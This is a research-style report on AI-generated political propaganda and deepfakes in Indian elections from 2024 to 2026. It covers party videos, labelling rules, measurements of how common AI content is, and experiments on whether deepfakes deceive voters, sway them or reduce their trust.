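*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, reports that fact-checkers and others who work against propaganda saw relatively few deepfakes, though they had expected deceptive ones to dominate. They saw a much wider range of other AI uses, such as songs and images of Modi with religious symbols or exaggerated muscles.

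### Attack videos that few people take for real

Many AI attacks on politicians are obviously fake. IRI's *Generative AI’s Growing Impact On Democracy* describes a 2024 video in which Congress put Modi's likeness on a singer whose lyrics accused him of handing the country to tycoons. During the Bihar campaign, Congress used an AI-generated monkey as a mascot. A reel of the monkey singing that the Election Commission was a vote thief drew nearly four million views, according to BOOM.

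Official reactions to such videos have depended heavily on the target. In May 2024, Kolkata police threatened people who shared a synthetic video of Mamata Banerjee, then chief minister of West Bengal, dancing. Modi called a similar video of himself a "delight", and Waghre suspects he was trying to outdo Banerjee.

Modi's party was less tolerant in September 2025, when the Bihar branch of Congress posted a 36-second video, labeled as AI, in which Modi's late mother appears to him in a dream and scolds him for his politics. Delhi police opened a case after a BJP complaint, and on 17 September the Patna High Court ordered the video's removal from social media. Hardly anyone could have mistaken the dream for a recording, so the objection was more about disrespect to Modi and his mother than about deception, and a label does not address disrespect.

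Two days earlier, the BJP's Assam branch had posted a video titled "Assam without BJP". It showed men in skullcaps and women in burqas at the state's landmarks and tea estates, and warned that the population would become 90% Muslim. The Wire reports that it also contained AI images of the Congress politicians Gaurav Gogoi and Rahul Gandhi and linked their party to Pakistan. Asaduddin Owaisi, who leads a mainly Muslim party, called the video "disgusting". A BJP minister in the state replied that the campaign was about illegal immigrants changing Assam's demography, according to SabrangIndia's *Manufactured Realities*.

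Viewers could recognise that the video showed an imagined future and still become more afraid of their Muslim neighbours. Rules against deception are therefore poorly suited to such material. If it is unlawful, that is because of how it portrays Muslims, and a hand-drawn cartoon with the same content would be unlawful for the same reason.

### Fakes made without AI, and disputes over what is real

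People often call a video a deepfake when it has only been cut. In late April 2024, a conventionally edited clip made Amit Shah, the home minister, appear to promise an end to the quotas in education and public jobs for disadvantaged castes and tribes. In the original speech, he had promised to end a quota for Muslims in Telangana. Delhi police opened a case and arrested a Congress social media organiser. That same week, Modi was complaining at rallies that opponents were using AI to fabricate statements by leaders.

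The BJP has also shared such fakes. During West Bengal's 2026 election, its official account in the state and Amit Malviya, who runs its national social media operation, shared a clip of a politician named Biswas apparently conceding defeat and listing seats his party would lose. The Quint, a news site with a fact-checking team, found the longer video, in which Biswas was alleging foul play after a security camera failed where voting machines were stored.

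Politicians have also blamed AI for real footage. Modi warned about deepfakes in November 2023 after seeing a video that appeared to show him performing a garba, a traditional dance. Waghre points out that the dancer was a real man who looks like him. This may have been an honest mistake, but Waghre also writes that the head of the BJP's social media operation tried to dismiss genuine videos as synthetic around the 2024 election, an example of the liar's dividend.

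Accusations of AI fakery have since become a routine part of campaigning. In Assam in 2026, the BJP and Congress argued over allegedly fabricated passport documents and accused each other of using AI to make or alter images, according to The Sentinel's *AI-Driven Disinformation Enters Assam's Election Battlefield for the First Time*. In November 2026, the BJP said that a picture of an opposition rally in Delhi, shared by the Congress politician Jagdish Thakor, was an AI image (Hindustan Times' *BJP slams Congress over 'AI image' of INDIA bloc's Ramlila Maidan rally* (2026)). The rally did take place, but an AI picture of a real event can give opponents a reason to question how many people came.

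### The state elections of spring 2026

#### Assam

In February 2026, the BJP's Assam branch posted an AI-generated video of the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at pictures of Muslim men, with the caption "No Mercy". The party deleted it after a public outcry. Sarma defended it as "symbolic", according to *Assembly Polls 2026*, a survey of the elections for BOOM (Rizwan, 2026). On 12 March, he said the party had been legally wrong to leave out the word "Bangladeshi", "but we will correct it and post it again." The Supreme Court declined to hear petitions about the video and sent the complainants to the state's high court, which held a hearing on 21 April, 12 days after Assam had voted (The Federal's *Use of artificial intelligence in Assam election campaign*).

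The largest count of AI content from these elections also concerns Assam. The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), a campaign group in the Netherlands, examined more than 2,400 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X from November 2025 to early April 2026. According to BOOM, the group judged that 432 of them were likely to be AI-generated, and these had more than 45 million views in total. Some were deepfakes of Gogoi, who led Congress in the state. One showed him reciting Pakistan's national anthem on India's Republic Day, and another showed him beside the head of Pakistan's army. Others showed an invented young Assamese woman talking to the camera about culture and politics. Most carried no AI label.

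DAHRD describes the 273 accounts behind this material as a "six-tier content factory", in which pages linked to Sarma and the BJP supplied speeches and themes, and supporters' pages and anonymous accounts turned them into short videos. Its main evidence of coordination is that the same videos appeared on many accounts within hours. This suggests organisation, but supporters copying one another could produce a similar pattern, and many of the accounts have undisclosed owners.

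One anonymous Instagram account, Politooons, received 40.2 million of the views with 102 posts, or nearly 400,000 views per post. The other 330 posts averaged about 15,000. DAHRD also says the network had a combined reach of over 400 million, but Assam has only about 35 million people, so the figure must count many people repeatedly or include many who live elsewhere. BOOM reports contradictory figures for likes, with just over 100,000 for all 432 posts but 4.57 million for Politooons alone.

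The Quint reports much smaller numbers from DAHRD's research: just over 150 AI-generated posts in three months, with nearly 1.4 million views, out of 8,635 analysed. That puts AI content at under 2% of posts, compared with 18% in the other account of the research. The periods differ and DAHRD may have selected the posts differently, so neither percentage can be taken as the share of AI content that an ordinary voter in Assam saw.

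These problems affect the finding about enforcement less. DAHRD recorded 119 violations of election rules, 15 of them linked to Sarma's personal account, and found that none had led to a public removal, warning or penalty. Thirty-one deepfake videos of Gogoi stayed online without any warning. The February 2026 rules had been in force for nearly seven weeks when Assam voted on 9 April. The shooting video did come down, but DAHRD thinks the account that posted it removed it.

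The BJP won 82 of Assam's 126 seats, and Gogoi lost his own. Rizwan says nobody can establish whether the AI content contributed to Gogoi's defeat.

#### West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu

In West Bengal, BOOM debunked a supposed security-camera image of Locket Chatterjee, a former BJP member of Parliament, at an office of the rival Trinamool Congress. A detection tool estimated a 99.9% likelihood that it was AI-generated. Another deepfake drew on the Election Commission's real deployment of about 240,000 paramilitary police to the state. Instagram accounts combined footage of convoys with an AI-manipulated clip in which Banerjee told an official that the situation was getting out of hand.

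Old and mislabelled footage of real events circulated alongside these fakes. People shared a video of security forces beating a crowd as if it came from West Bengal, but BOOM traced it to Bangladesh, partly from a number plate in Bengali script. On counting day, people claimed that a video of Holi celebrations on Kolkata's Howrah Bridge showed BJP supporters celebrating early results.

In Kerala, the BJP, Congress and the Left all used AI-generated videos, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Used to Manipulate Voters in Kerala Elections* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage. Two of the fakes that BOOM checked were pictures of Modi presented as behind-the-scenes shots of his campaign. One showed a large camera crew surrounding him as he met women workers. Both fakes suggested that genuine campaign photographs were staged.

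The best-known fake in Tamil Nadu imitated a cover of the news magazine Frontline and predicted a "Vijay wave" for the film star Vijay's new party, which later won the most seats. Frontline said the cover was fabricated and blamed Vijay's supporters. Rizwan does not say whether anyone used AI to make it, and an ordinary image editor would have been enough.

#### Unlabelled videos from party accounts

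The Quint's fact-checkers searched for AI-generated videos about the elections in these four states between January and April. *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* reports that they found at least 19 that neither the users nor the platforms had labelled. Several came from official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK. One BJP reel celebrated a real event, the 2024 listing of a royal burial site in Assam as a World Heritage Site. Another showed Gandhi and Gogoi laughing and then running away from the public.

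This was a keyword search for problem cases, so it cannot show what share of AI videos went unlabelled. Some of the 19 predate 20 February, when the new platform duties began, and others may be too cartoonish to meet the legal definition of SGI. But a party's official account is the easiest place to check for labels, because the party knows how it made the video and the platform knows who posted it. If labelling fails there, it is unlikely to work on anonymous accounts.

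### How common are deepfakes?

WhatsApp is central to Indian campaigning, but encryption keeps its messages private, so researchers ask users to donate their data. In an early project, described in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella collected material from about 400 users in rural India and examined some 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen were AI-generated. Tech Policy Press cites a similar result from Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, where 1% (about 19) of 1,858 viral messages from 500 mobile users contained AI content.

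The main baseline for the general election is *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026), a larger study in the same state. The researchers recruited 3,547 people across nine districts, who donated data from roughly 6,500 WhatsApp groups between March and July 2024. The data contained 2.1 million images. An AI model screened a random tenth of them, a second model checked the ones the first flagged, and experts reviewed 3,158 by eye.

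This procedure identified 0.7% of the images as AI-generated. To account for those the first model missed, the researchers tested it on images of known origin and rechecked a sample of the images it had discarded. This raised the estimate to 1.1% (95% confidence interval: 0.9% to 1.8%). The screening was weakest on the most realistic fakes, catching 98% of test images from one popular generator but only 49% from another that produces more photographic results.

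Most of the AI images were harmless. About two-thirds served to keep up social contact, such as good-morning greetings and pictures of gods. Only 3.7% were explicitly political. If that proportion also holds for the images the models missed, political AI images made up about 4 in every 10,000 pictures. Of the small number that took a party's side, 84% favoured the BJP. AI images were less likely than other images to be forwarded many times on WhatsApp.

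The study is limited to still images in one state, but much of the deception in 2024 was in audio. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which ran a tipline for suspicious clips during the election, reported few deepfakes but more videos with synthetic audio tracks, as well as many conventionally edited fakes (World Economic Forum, 2024). The Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh clips had synthetic audio, so a study of images would have missed both.

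Misleading pictures were common in Indian politics before these tools existed. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (Garimella and Eckles, 2020) found that about 13% of images sampled from public political WhatsApp groups before the 2019 election were known misinformation. The comparison with 2024 is rough because political groups attract more propaganda than the family and neighbourhood groups that people also donated data from. Still, the 2019 figure shows how much false material campaigners could spread without AI.

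#### What fact-checkers count

AI-generated content accounted for 219 of the 1,067 fact-checks BOOM published in 2025 (20.5%), up from 108 (8.35%) in 2024, according to *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026). The share grew faster than the number of AI-related fact-checks because BOOM published fewer fact-checks overall, down from about 1,290 in 2024 if its 2024 percentage is right.

Most of those 219 items were not about elections. Chowdhury classes 78 as "AI slop", low-quality filler such as film stars at a Hindu festival or tigers attacking villagers. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many of which showed generals and ministers making false admissions about the military conflict with Pakistan that May. BOOM published 77 fact-checks about the Bihar election, of which 9 (about 12%) concerned deepfakes of political leaders and 16 concerned claims about stolen votes. Alt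 News, another fact-checker, examined only 39 AI-generated videos or images in 2025, but parties, politicians or media outlets had helped to spread 10 of them (Alt News).

The fact-checker BOOM's 20% and the WhatsApp sample's 1% can both be right because they are shares of different things. Chauchard and Garimella calculated AI images as a share of all images in the donated groups, including birthday greetings and school notices. BOOM calculated AI items as a share of the claims it chose to debunk, all of which were false or misleading. Its staff look for claims that are spreading, seem harmful and can be checked, and improving detection tools may make AI content easier to debunk. A fact-checker also counts each fake once, however many people saw it, whereas a sample of messages includes a popular fake every time it turns up.

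Fact-checkers' counts are therefore more useful for noticing new kinds of deception than for estimating what people ordinarily see, which samples do better. The count that most closely matches the samples comes from Google's Project Shakti, a fact-checking collaboration during the 2024 election. According to Tech Policy Press, only 2% of the stories the project reviewed involved deepfakes or other AI content, so AI was rare that year even among claims that fact-checkers considered suspicious.

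Whether AI content has stayed rare depends partly on why it was rare in 2024. Chauchard and Garimella point to the effort AI still required, the low cost of ordinary fakes, and viewers' distrust of glossy synthetic pictures. Waghre thinks parties lacked the technology and skills, and expects them to use AI more as the tools improve. The evidence since then fits Waghre's view better. BOOM's AI count doubled in a year, and one account in Assam drew 40 million views with AI reels. But this evidence comes from people who were looking for AI, so a new sample of ordinary messages would be a much better test.

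### What the Election Commission has told parties to do

The Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs India's elections, has issued its own directions on synthetic content. These apply to parties and candidates, whereas MeitY's rules apply to platforms. The Commission issued the first direction midway through the 2024 general election, after a petition in the Delhi High Court.

| Date | Labels | Removal | Other duties |
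|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None specified | Parties remove deepfakes within three hours of notice | Party accounts must not post material that breaks existing law or campaign rules |
| January 2025 | Parties label AI content prominently | No new limit | None |
| October 2025 | Label covers at least 10% of the display, or the first 10% of an audio clip | Parties remove misleading content within three hours | Name the creator, keep records, and do not use a person's likeness deceptively without consent |
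| April 2026 press note | Parties label AI content clearly and disclose its source | Platforms act on unlawful or misleading AI content within three hours of a report | Follow the ban on election material in the 48 hours before polling ends |

The October 2025 direction applies to all elections until further orders, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025). MeitY dropped the same 10% figure from its draft rules, but the Commission still applied it to the 2026 election in Tamil Nadu (Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls*), so parties there faced a stricter labelling standard than platforms did.

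The Commission issued the 2026 press note on 19 April, ten days after Assam and Kerala voted. It reported that officials had identified and acted on more than 11,000 social media posts since 15 March. Action could include opening a police case or publishing a rebuttal. The Statesman's *ECI tightens digital poll oversight, cracks down on misleading AI content* describes an effort that covered much more than AI, including breaches of campaign rules, falsehoods about voting and threats to public order. Some coverage places the figure directly after the passage on AI, as if all the posts were synthetic. The Commission did not say how many of the posts involved AI or how many came from parties.

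Posts on parties' own accounts suggest poor compliance with the labelling directions. Waghre found that few if any of the divisive AI posts from official BJP accounts in 2025 followed them. The Quint's 19 videos, which include posts by Congress and the DMK, suggest the same for 2026. The 2025 video of Modi's mother did carry a label, but a court ordered its removal.

The Commission's task is difficult partly because it has to police the most powerful producers of this material. Bellingcat's *How India's Ruling Party is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech* examined about 1,050 political posts from the official accounts of the main parties in Assam and West Bengal, all from one December before the elections. Every party appeared to use AI imagery, but the headline finding was about the BJP's use of AI to boost hate speech. Opposition parties already accuse the Commission of favouring the BJP, above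 all in a revision of the electoral rolls that removed about nine million names in West Bengal. The Commission therefore has good reason to publish its decisions on AI complaints against each party, but the 11,000 figure is not broken down by party.

Seven more states vote in 2027, and intelligence officials quoted in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) expect "anti-national elements" to spread AI videos of leading politicians. The fake admissions attributed to Indian generals in 2025 give that warning some basis. But in the best-documented election cases, the accounts responsible belonged to Indian parties or supported them. In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals asked the parties to promise publicly not to make deceptive synthetic media, but according to Waghre, none made that promise.

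## Do deepfakes change what voters believe, how they vote or whom they trust?

Deepfakes can deceive voters and lower their opinion of a politician, but in several experiments false text, audio or conventionally edited video did about as much harm. Nobody knows whether deepfakes change election results, because researchers have asked people how they would vote but not observed how they voted. There is little evidence so far that seeing a deepfake makes people trust institutions less.

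*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review published in 2025, found only 22 papers on whether deepfakes alter beliefs, memories or behaviour. Many of the fakes researchers tested are out of date. Some papers published in 2025 and 2026 describe experiments from 2021 or earlier, when fakes often had visible glitches and actors supplied the voices. Research on whether people can spot synthetic media has kept up better with the technology.

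### Can people tell real recordings from synthetic ones?

Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 untrained viewers 36 clips, half of them real, and asked which were AI-generated. Guessing would score 50%. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. The tools used to make the fakes included Google's Veo 3. There were only six clips of each type, so one or two unusually good fakes could have shifted these figures a lot.

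A much larger test, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), used footage of crisis events. Three reviewers judged each of about 17,850 videos. They could look at 16 still frames from a video before deciding, which few people do on a phone. They could also answer "uncertain", which did not count as correct.

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people listened to English audio clips and judged whether each was real. The fakes came from 138 voice systems.

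| Study | Material | Correct on synthetic items | Correct on real items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Short videos on historical, film and nature themes | 43% to 79%, depending on the method | 64% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Videos of crisis events | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| Müller and Choong | English speech | 71.2% | 64.1% |

People were already bad at telling AI-generated media from real media before the current tools arrived. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), more than 3,000 people scored below 50% on images and no higher than 60% on any other medium.

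Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that listeners have become more suspicious of everything. That is plausible, but some of the real recordings in the 2026 game came from newer collections and may have been harder to judge. Accuracy on fakes in that game also varied by voice system. Listeners caught 75% of the fakes from older types of system but only 61% of those from commercial voice-cloning services, which a campaign would be more likely to use.

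If people judged clips in daily life as accurately as they did in the 2026 game, most of the clips they rejected would be genuine. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 clips are fake, close to the share of AI images that Chauchard and Garimella found on WhatsApp in 2024. Listeners would catch seven of the fakes and dismiss about 355 real recordings.

People are probably less suspicious when nobody has asked them to look for fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a 2023 experiment, people who got no warning and saw one deepfake among five videos were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only real videos.

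Outside the laboratory, many people judge a clip by its politics rather than its sound. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a March 2024 post that shared a supposed recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan. The man who posted it accused al-Burhan of orchestrating an attack on civilians. Sudanese fact-checkers found that the recording was AI-generated, but only 10.3% of the comments raised that possibility. Most people who rejected the clip did so because it clashed with their political views. People who comment on such posts are not typical citizens, but these commenters were reacting to a deepfake that actually circulated during a war.

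### Do viewers believe what a deepfake shows?

In one of the first experiments on political deepfakes, published in 2020, researchers showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the whole video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele appears and reveals the trick. Others saw a 4-second or 26-second version without that ending. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult.

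About 15% of those who saw the 4-second version said yes, as did 16% of those who saw the 26-second version and 17% of those who saw the full video. The deceptive cuts did not lead more people to believe that Obama had said the insult, but they did leave more people unsure. Of those who saw the cuts, 35% and 37% answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. Obama was unlikely to say such a thing, so a subtler fake might have deceived more people. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that saw no video.

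In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested whether AI makes a lie more believable to 5,750 participants. They hired a professional actor and worked with companies to make new deepfakes of political scandals, then presented the same scandals to other participants as text or audio. More than 40% of a representative sample of Americans believed the deepfakes, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. About as many believed the text and audio versions.

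This experiment is the best evidence that deepfakes deceive people no more than older kinds of lie, but it is weaker than its date suggests because its fakes are at least five years old. Other researchers were already citing it in 2021. A more recent Irish experiment gives some reason to think the result still holds. Its researchers invented damaging but plausible stories about two leading politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, and presented them as audio, video or plain text among true news items. The deepfakes fooled some participants but were not clearly more effective than the text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*.

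A fake video can mislead viewers even if they don't find it very credible. For *Beyond Credibility* (2025), researchers showed 802 people the same false message from the same politician as a deepfake, a conventionally edited fake, or a real video in a false context. Participants did not find the deepfake or the edited fake very credible, but both left them with a false belief. A viewer may think a clip looks odd and still assume that the politician holds roughly those views.

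### Do deepfakes damage politicians?

A deepfake can damage a politician even when viewers don't believe it. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber surveyed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times within a week. Participants watched either a genuine speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, the senior Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacked immigrants.

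In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought worse of both politicians afterwards. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already rated them very low. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The deepfakes did not change opinions on the issues either. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

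The experiment took place in 2021 and used imperfect fakes of implausible speeches. A better fake might do more harm because people believe it, or less because its content is milder. In another American and Dutch experiment, with 1,187 participants, people found a deepfake with plausible content more credible, but one with implausible content did more damage to the politician. A campaign that wants to hurt an opponent may therefore gain more from an implausible fake than from a plausible one.

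Researchers disagree about whether AI makes this damage worse. Barari and colleagues found that deepfakes harmed politicians about as much as other fakes and negative campaign advertisements did. In *Beyond Credibility*, a deepfake hurt the politician but a conventionally edited fake did not. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos of sex, corruption and prejudice scandals harmed an innocent politician whether or not they were made with AI, while text alone did not, which suggests that video itself caused the harm. That experiment used several messages, so its result depends less on the quirks of a single clip than that of *Beyond Credibility*, which tested one message from one politician.

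If a fake video's effect depends on its being a video rather than on whether AI made it, conventionally edited videos are as worrying as deepfakes. The edited video in which Amit Shah seemed to promise an end to caste quotas, for example, could have done as much damage as a deepfake of the same promise.

### Do deepfakes change votes?

None of these experiments recorded an actual vote. The one with 2,085 people came closest because it asked about voting intentions, which the fake scandal videos reduced. But saying "I would not vote for this person" just after watching a scandal has no consequences for the participant and may not predict how they vote.

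The most relevant Indian experiment tested written falsehoods rather than deepfakes. Daxecker and Prasad (2025) surveyed 2,885 voters in person after West Bengal's 2021 state election for *Preaching to the converted*. The BJP had campaigned there on the claim that the state government favoured Muslims over Hindus. Interviewers read some participants a false statement that Yogi Adityanath, a senior BJP leader and Hindu priest, had really made, that the chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, allowed Muslim processions but not Hindu ones. They also showed it as a newspaper clipping with his photograph. Other participants heard a Muslim party leader's opposite accusation, and a control group heard only that a Hindu and a Muslim festival sometimes overlap. Everyone then said what the government should do when the festivals overlap.

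Adityanath's statement had no significant effect on voters as a whole. Among those who heard it, 8% said the government should help Hindus, compared with 5% of the control group. Hindus who did not support the BJP, the voters the party most wanted to win over, did not move towards its position.

Among BJP supporters, the share who wanted the government to favour Hindus was 9.5% in the control group, 31.2% among those who heard Adityanath, and 22.2% among those who heard the Muslim leader make the opposite accusation. When interviewers added that an independent investigation had found Adityanath's claim false, the share was 9.4%, nearly the same as in the control group. Daxecker and Prasad had expected BJP supporters to resist the correction.

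These results suggest that a false claim of this kind wins a party few new voters. They are weaker evidence about fakes that attack a candidate personally, because the experiment measured opinions about religious policy. The experiment's correction, which an interviewer delivered in person seconds after the lie, was also far better than any that most voters get during a campaign.

### Do deepfakes reduce trust in news or government?

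The experiment with the fake Obama video is often cited as evidence that deepfakes reduce trust in news. People who saw a deceptive version were more likely to be unsure whether Obama had insulted Trump, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had trusted it beforehand.

But the deceptive versions lowered trust by only 0.015 points on a four-point scale by making people more uncertain. The researchers found no separate direct effect, so average trust hardly differed between people who saw the deceptive versions and people who saw the full video. Deepfakes could therefore reduce trust by creating uncertainty, but the loss from one video would be too small for anyone to notice.

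Vaishnaw's warning at the summit was about trust in institutions. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *False failures, real distrust*. In June 2023, they showed some participants an AI-generated image of a collapsed bridge in their own country, and asked everyone whether they trusted the government to do the right thing. The image had a small effect among the 303 Americans, whose average distrust on a five-point scale was 3.48 if they had seen it and 3.19 if they had not. It had no significant effect among the 310 Singaporeans.

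The control group saw nothing, so the experiment cannot show that AI caused the American result. A real photograph of a collapsed bridge, or a sentence about one, might have had the same effect, because people who believe a bridge has collapsed have good reason to think less of those responsible for it. To isolate the effect of deepfakes, researchers would need to tell participants that the image was fake and see whether their distrust remained.

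A more worrying possibility is that people will stop believing genuine evidence. Müller and Choong's result on real speech is some evidence for this, as is Barari and colleagues' finding that party loyalty affected judgements of real political videos more than judgements of deepfakes. A politician caught on tape could exploit both tendencies by calling the recording fake.

### Does the liar's dividend work?

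Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. Researchers tested the idea in five online experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022, and they explain it in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*.

Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive remark. Some read about it and some watched a video. In four of the experiments, some then read a made-up statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false. One version stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents. The control group saw no response.

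Among people who read about the scandal, both excuses raised support for the politician. Pleading uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of the control group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw an excuse. Support rose slightly even among people who backed the other party.

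The excuses were much less effective against video. In February 2021, neither excuse helped. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but pleading uncertainty still had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that growing familiarity with deepfakes may explain the change, since the share of people who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the second experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when voters may have been quicker to side with their own party. If familiarity was the reason, the excuse has probably become more effective since.

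Another of the experiments raises doubts about how much the liar's dividend depends on deepfakes. Politicians who called a true story misinformation won more support than those who apologised, but not significantly more than those who simply denied it. Politicians denied true stories long before anyone could clone a voice, and part of the dividend may just be what they have always gained by lying confidently.

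Accusations of fakery can also make people doubt genuine evidence. In a separate experiment with 788 people, calling a genuine video misinformation or disinformation made it less credible to viewers, and the effect was still present three days later. The accusation did not change their views on the policy discussed in the video.

#### The Thiagarajan recordings

An Indian case from 2023 shows how hard it can be to check such a claim. In April, K. Annamalai, who led the BJP in Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording in which a voice said to be that of Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, accused members of his own party, the DMK, of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the clip "fabricated" and "machine-generated", according to Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). The Hindu reported that he also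 said a technical analysis "clearly shows it is not authentic".

Three days later, Annamalai released a clearer 56-second clip in which the same voice criticised the DMK and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang" and pointed out that nobody had said where the recordings came from.

Rest of World had three teams examine both clips through a rapid-response service run by WITNESS. The teams disagreed about the first clip. Reality Defender, a detection company, called it "very likely fake", partly because some words were missing or mispronounced. DeepMedia, another company, could not decide because of the noise. Researchers at the University of Naples compared the clip with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches and found that the opening matched his voice but the rest diverged from it, perhaps also because of noise. All three teams judged the second clip authentic.

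Thiagarajan may therefore have been right about one recording and wrong about the other. Few voters would have followed the case closely enough to tell the two clips apart, and a politician who can show that one recording is doubtful can easily cast doubt on the next. Poor sound hides the flaws in a fake and makes it harder to prove that a real recording is genuine.

Claiming that a recording is fake does not always keep a candidate in the race. The Quint reports that a politician named Rawat withdrew his nomination after complaining to the police that people were sharing a "doctored" video.

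Some recordings may be partly real. During West Bengal's 2026 election, people shared a video of the former minister Humayun Kabir apparently discussing a deal worth 1,000 crore (10 billion) rupees with the BJP to split the Muslim vote. Sarkar and Mittal write in *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes* that later scrutiny suggested portions of it had been altered with AI. Calling a partly altered clip either "real" or "fake" is misleading, and voters need to know which sentences were altered.

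### How well do these results apply to India?

Most deepfake experiments took place in the United States and Europe. Ahmed and colleagues got different results when they tested the same kind of image on Americans and Singaporeans, so an American result may not hold in Bihar. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* similarly criticizes alarmist predictions, which tend to assume that people everywhere use and respond to technology in the same way.

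Language could matter a great deal. Müller and Choong tested only English, and the quality of voice cloning varies between languages and accents. In 2023, DeepMedia's chief executive argued that the second clip was real partly because it would be extremely difficult to reproduce Thiagarajan's southern Indian accent so accurately with existing systems. That argument is weaker now. By May 2024, cloned voices of Hindi news anchors were announcing fake opinion polls in Delhi, Rebelo (2024) reported in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones*. Experts told Rebelo that Indian deepfakes would become more sophisticated as developers built tools for Indian languages. Listeners who are used to clumsy fakes in their own language may be slow to notice the improvement.

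Deepfakes are probably more effective in private messages than in survey experiments. A clip on WhatsApp often comes from a relative or neighbour, whom people trust more than a stranger running an experiment. Compression also blurs flaws that might reveal a fake, and fact-checkers may never see the clip. But people in a group chat can ask each other whether a clip is real, which participants in an online survey usually cannot do.

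People who have recently started using the internet may be easier to deceive. Barari and colleagues found that political knowledge and digital skills protected people better than short warnings did. Among the Americans who saw the fake bridge collapse, those with more education expressed less distrust of the government. But people new to the internet aren't necessarily new to politics. Interviewers for the West Bengal survey spoke to voters face to face, mostly in Bengali, and the BJP's false claim did not persuade those who didn't support the party.

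### Can small effects decide an election?

Experiments probably exaggerate the effect of an average deepfake because participants have to watch it. Many voters in an election never see the fake, and those who do may also hear the candidate's denial, a friend's opinion and many other messages.

In other respects they may understate it. Participants usually see a fake once, but a campaign can repeat it for weeks, and the American participants who saw the fake Pelosi twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once. Campaigns can also reach large numbers of people. More than 50 million AI-generated calls reportedly went out in two months around India's 2024 general election, though some were ordinary outreach (DiResta, 2026, *Democracy vs Deepfakes*).

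A fake that appears the night before polling, as the BJP's audio clips did in Maharashtra in 2024, can still hurt a candidate even if the damage fades within a week.

A small effect can decide a close race. If 30,000 of a constituency's 200,000 voters saw a deepfake and 1% of them switched from the candidate it targeted to the main rival, those 300 voters would change the gap between the two by 600 votes. That would defeat a candidate who would otherwise have won by 500 votes, but not one who would have won by 5,000. The 1% is invented because no experiment provides a reliable figure. So small a shift would also be hard to detect in an election survey, so the lack of proof that a deepfake has swung an election does not show that none has.

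The main counterargument is that people mostly accept and share falsehoods that suit them. A fake that circulates among a party's supporters can get millions of views without winning the party any votes. The West Bengal experiment supports this view, since the false claim affected only people who already backed the BJP. The deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma complicate it, because they did the most harm among people who had liked the politician. The purpose of the fake may explain the difference. A false claim about religious favouritism gives a party's own supporters another reason to be angry, while a fake confession gives the target's supporters a reason not to vote. A fake confession could therefore lose the target votes if it reaches those supporters.

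A video can set off communal violence without persuading swing voters, because a riot can start among people who already hate their neighbours. Those people were the easiest to persuade in the West Bengal experiment, though it measured their opinions about processions, not their willingness to hurt anyone. A video that has almost no effect on a million viewers overall can still be disastrous if it sends a few dozen of them into the street.

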